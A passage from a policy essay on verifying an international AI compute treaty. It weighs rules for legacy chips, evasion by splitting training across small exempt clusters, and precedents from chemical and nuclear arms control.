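Suppose, for illustration, that sales records have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site within six months, whistleblowers 25% and power data 20%. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 42%, so the violator has a 58% chance of getting caught. That might deter a government with a lot to lose, but probably not one that expects the forbidden model to give it a decisive advantage.

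False alarms make it harder to act on weak signals. For example, 30,000 buildings might be possible sites for a hidden cluster, and two independent signals might each flag the real site half the time and any other building 5% of the time. If inspectors visit every building flagged by either signal, they have a 75% chance of visiting the real site but must make about 2,900 visits. Visiting only the buildings flagged by both signals reduces this to about 75 visits, but lowers the chance to 25%.

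The signals also all weaken as violations get smaller, because a small site needs less power, fewer workers and fewer purchases. If a violator split a run of 10²⁶ operations into groups of 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty starts monitoring, it would need about 1,000 sites and many accomplices. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only ten sites. MIRI's argument is therefore convincing for large training runs but much less so for runs near the draft treaty's limit.

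Nuclear arms control has a fairly good record of catching violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed some. This record leaves out any violations that nobody has discovered. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than a small cluster of chips, because they produce sound waves that a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations can pick up.

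Governments will have to decide how much undetected computing to accept. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a year they needed to enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests. As War on the Rocks points out, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

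## What an agreement can do with chips it cannot verify

Many old chips will have a known owner and address, but nobody will be able to check well enough what they compute. For some chips, this may be temporary. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-center computing could become verifiable after five years of serious effort, so an agreement signed before then needs an interim rule for these chips. It also needs a permanent rule for any chip that no retrofit works for.

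| Rule for an old chip | Cost to the owner | What the verifier must check | How a party could gain by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | None | That the chip really is old | Train on old chips, or pass off new ones as old |
| Exempt it in small clusters | None for small owners | The size of each cluster, and whether clusters work together | Split a forbidden job among exempt clusters |
| Move it to a monitored site | Transport, lost working time, some secrecy | That every declared chip arrives and none leaves | Leave some chips behind |
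| Keep it switched off | All income from the chip | That it stays off | Leave the agreement and switch it back on |
| Allow only low-risk uses | Income from other uses | Roughly what the chip is doing | Disguise forbidden work as permitted work |
| Buy it back | Little, if the price is fair | That the chip is genuine and works | Hand in broken chips and spend the money on new ones |
| Destroy it | Its whole remaining value | Its identity, once | Destroy worn-out chips and hide good ones |

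### How the draft treaty combines these rules

The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and co-authors (2025) uses four of these rules. It exempts small clusters, requires larger ones to move to monitored sites, lets them run permitted work there, and requires whatever inspectors can't check to be switched off.

The treaty would require registration and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning with more than 10²³. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored.

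*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime based on the draft treaty. States would bring all clusters above the size limit into monitored data centers and track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the draft treaty would bring the chips together.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies and individuals could keep ownership of their chips while the chips sat in approved buildings. Cloud customers already use chips they never see. A large data center could presumably become a monitored site itself, so mainly owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips.

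The draft allows several ways to check what chips are doing: inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, features in the chips, equipment around them, short-notice inspections and re-runs of declared jobs. An old chip with no useful security features can therefore stay in use if the other methods give enough assurance. If they don't, Article VII requires the owner to switch it off, with continuous checks that it stays off.

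A standard of "enough assurance" would be open to abuse, because a government that wanted to weaken a rival could keep insisting that it wasn't satisfied and so force the rival's chips out of use. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as enough and on who would settle disputes. Barnett mentions a less drastic fallback than taking the chips out of use, in which the owner lets inspectors see all the work the chips do. This would expose the owner's secrets but let it keep its income from the chips.

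### Keeping chips switched off

At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out round the clock earns about $22,800 a year after electricity. An owner with 10,000 of them would lose up to $228 million for every year the chips stayed off. Barnett treats shutdown as a last resort because it also ends the use of existing AI services.

Shutdown is easy to check, though. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do it. The operator can cut power to the whole building, which also stops any ordinary computers there, or unplug only the AI chips while cameras or inspectors watch. Inspectors can be more certain if technicians remove the chips from their racks, which disconnects them from power, cooling and the network.

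But the owner still has the chips. If a government expelled the inspectors and restored power to 100,000 H100s, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours at 40% of peak speed. If the chips had been taken out of their racks, the government would first have to rebuild the cluster. Monitored chips that are still running carry the same risk, and their cluster would not need to be rebuilt.

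### Exempting small clusters

Because of the 16-H100 limit, inspectors don't have to visit every laboratory with a server or two. A single exempt cluster of that size is also slow, needing about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But it would pass 10²², where the treaty is supposed to start monitoring training, in 18 days.

Several exempt clusters working together are more dangerous. Rahman simulated an evader who links them over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and is willing to train for two years. With fast 8-bit arithmetic, two clusters of 16 H100s would be enough to exceed the 10²⁴ limit, and the hardware would cost $1.6 million.

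Large runs are much harder to split up this way. For 10²⁶ operations, the evader would need 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion worth of hardware, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single place with a fifth as much computing. An exemption of this size therefore undermines the draft treaty's limit far more than it would a limit of 10²⁶. The estimates for large networks are less certain, because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training together.

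Old chips are especially useful to this evader. Fifty A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, so they are exempt, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. With more memory, each cluster can hold a larger model, which makes training across many sites more efficient. Rahman wants the treaty to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, which would cut the largest exempt group of A100s from 50 to 16. According to the simulation, an evader would then need about five times as many clusters to produce an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. Rahman, Barnett and Scher all work at MIRI, so this objection comes from colleagues who want the treaty to succeed.

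Better algorithms would weaken the exemption further. In two years, 16 H100s can perform about 4 × 10²³ operations. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would be within reach of one exempt cluster after about ten months. Rahman assumes that the treaty's restrictions on research would slow progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, which would extend this to a little over two years. Two of the other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* exempt clusters with less computing power than about 100 or 1,000 H100s, so their exemptions would fail sooner if the goal were to prevent the same capability.

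### Allowing only low-risk uses

An owner loses much less if old chips can keep answering users' questions. The bandwidth limits described earlier are one way to restrict chips to this use, but Scher and Thiergart warn that limits strict enough to hinder training might allow text but not images or video, which need more data transfer. They also consider firmware that makes a chip useful only for running models, but they expect it to need chips that the manufacturer has hardened against tampering, which rules out most old chips.

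What counts as low-risk depends on which models exist. Barnett considers it safe to keep running today's models under the treaty, but not a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to check which model each permitted cluster was running, and the exemption for small clusters would become hard to justify. No known method can prove to another government that every copy of a model is gone, so deleting the dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem.

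### Buying chips back or destroying them

Buying back all the legacy chips would be very expensive, but governments could buy only those that are hardest to verify, such as Nvidia's A100s, which lack confidential computing. Rahman prices an A100 at $7,000, so the roughly one million that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 would cost $7 billion. By comparison, the 4.3 million Hopper chips would cost about $108 billion at Rahman's price of $25,000 for an H100.

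Many owners would refuse $7,000, because a fully rented A100 would earn that much, after electricity costs, in less than eight months at last December's rental price of $1.35 an hour. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract broken or idle chips, so inspectors would have to test each one before paying for it. As a cheaper option, Scher and Thiergart suggest offering universities and small start-ups tax incentives or help with infrastructure if they put their chips in large data centers.

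After inspectors have identified a chip and watched its destruction, they never have to check it again, and no government can switch it back on. A chip put in storage instead could be used again if reliable monitoring equipment arrives in the early 2030s, but one stored in 2027 may not be worth much by 2032.

The United States and China would probably disagree about destroying chips that cannot be verified. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power on its territory as China, so it would give up far more if both countries destroyed the same share of their chips. China would have good reason to object if the agreement exempted old chips, because the United States would then keep far more unmonitored computing power.

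### Proposals that start from new chips

Most proposals for security features in new chips say little about old ones. Petrie, who proposes embedded off-switches, acknowledges only that new accelerators take years to displace older ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects a significant share of the world's computing power to remain outside any hardware controls for a substantial period before that share shrinks. Baker and colleagues discuss new chips that work only if their owners comply with the rules, but note that states may first have to find older clusters by other means, such as satellite images.

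*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest plan for old chips. New AI chips would come with the flexHEG features described earlier. For chips without them, an international body would take a census using chip makers' records and any government registries. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would make random visits to check that each chip was still with its registered owner and wasn't part of a powerful unregistered cluster. The parties could also require extra oversight of large clusters of old chips, or ban them. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would send some of the chips back for retrofitting, but don't estimate how many.

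Registration is a small burden for owners, and it would give inspectors a list of chips if the parties later wanted stricter rules. But a registry with occasional inspections can't show what a chip did between visits. Aarne and Petrie accept that some computing power will go unaccounted for, and expect the amount to become comparable to that from other minor sources, such as gaming chips.

Aarne and Petrie can accept this because their goal differs from Barnett's. They argue that the actors with the most computing power will continue to have the most capable models, and can use them to defend against whatever others train on leftover chips. On this view, an agreement needs to govern only the most advanced models of the day. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from ever training a catastrophically dangerous model, so the absolute amount of untracked computing power matters, even if it is a small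 share of the total. Aarne and Petrie's argument is reasonable for an agreement that lets supervised development continue, but it doesn't apply to the draft treaty, which would halt development and so also stop the defenders from getting further ahead.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production of chemical weapons and has a separate process for weapons that already existed. States declared their stockpiles and destroyed them under international supervision. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The two rivals therefore held about 97% of the declared total, so the stockpiles were even more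 concentrated than AI chips are.

Both countries destroyed everything they had declared, which is an impressive result for a treaty between rivals. But it was slow. The United States finished in July 2023, after more than 30 years of work, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Most AI chips would wear out before such a programme ended. (Chips should be much faster to destroy, since they contain no nerve gas.)

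The comparison also fails because old AI chips still make money for their owners, whereas VOA describes the American weapons as obsolete. The OPCW could verify only what states declared. It and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks, and four countries remain outside the convention. An AI agreement that destroyed every declared old chip would likewise miss any chips that members hid or that countries outside the agreement held.

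Nuclear inspections are a closer match for chips that stay in use or in storage. Scher and Thiergart cite START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent for continuously monitoring a site's perimeter and gates. Similar monitoring could show that no chips had left a data center. Rahman points out that from 2011 the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities, with up to 18 visits a year. That rate would be far too low for data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the world has about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and visiting each of them once would take almost 28 years at 18 visits a year. Many of those buildings contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that too. Concentrating the chips in fewer places would make permanent monitoring more practical.

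### Whether owners would hide chips or stock up

Strict rules give owners a reason to hide chips before anyone counts them. This incentive is limited for companies, because it is hard to rent out a chip without telling customers that it exists. Compensating companies, or letting them keep earning money from their chips at a monitored site, would remove much of the remaining incentive.

Softer rules for declared chips are a good way to win over companies, but they achieve little with a state that intends to cheat. A government that wants chips for a secret project doesn't need customers, and money is unlikely to change its mind. It would hide chips under any rule that let inspectors see what it did with them. Exempting declared chips completely would remove the need to hide them, but only because the government could then do the forbidden work on them.

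A lenient agreement that exempted every chip sold before a cut-off date would make it legal to stockpile chips before then. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may do this to keep some computing power outside monitoring. Companies might do the same, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that costly rules push users towards ungoverned alternatives, and old chips would be the obvious one. Even without a rush to buy, the exempt stock would grow about 2.5-fold in each year between the announcement and the cut-off if the recent growth rate continued. A rush could make it grow faster, if factories could keep up.

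The draft treaty largely avoids this problem because its size limit doesn't depend on when a chip was made. A cluster larger than 16 H100s has to go to a monitored site whether its owner bought it before or after the treaty, so buying early helps only someone who also manages to hide the chips.

An agreement that treated old chips more leniently could limit the exemption to chips delivered before the negotiations became public. Buyers would then gain nothing by rushing to buy more chips, and inspectors could check delivery dates against the chip makers' records. The parties could also conduct the census before any stricter rule took effect. They could promise that owners who declared their chips could keep using them at monitored sites, and that anyone caught with undeclared chips would lose them. Owners would have to believe that promise, which would be difficult if the agreement also let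 a dissatisfied rival have the declared chips switched off.
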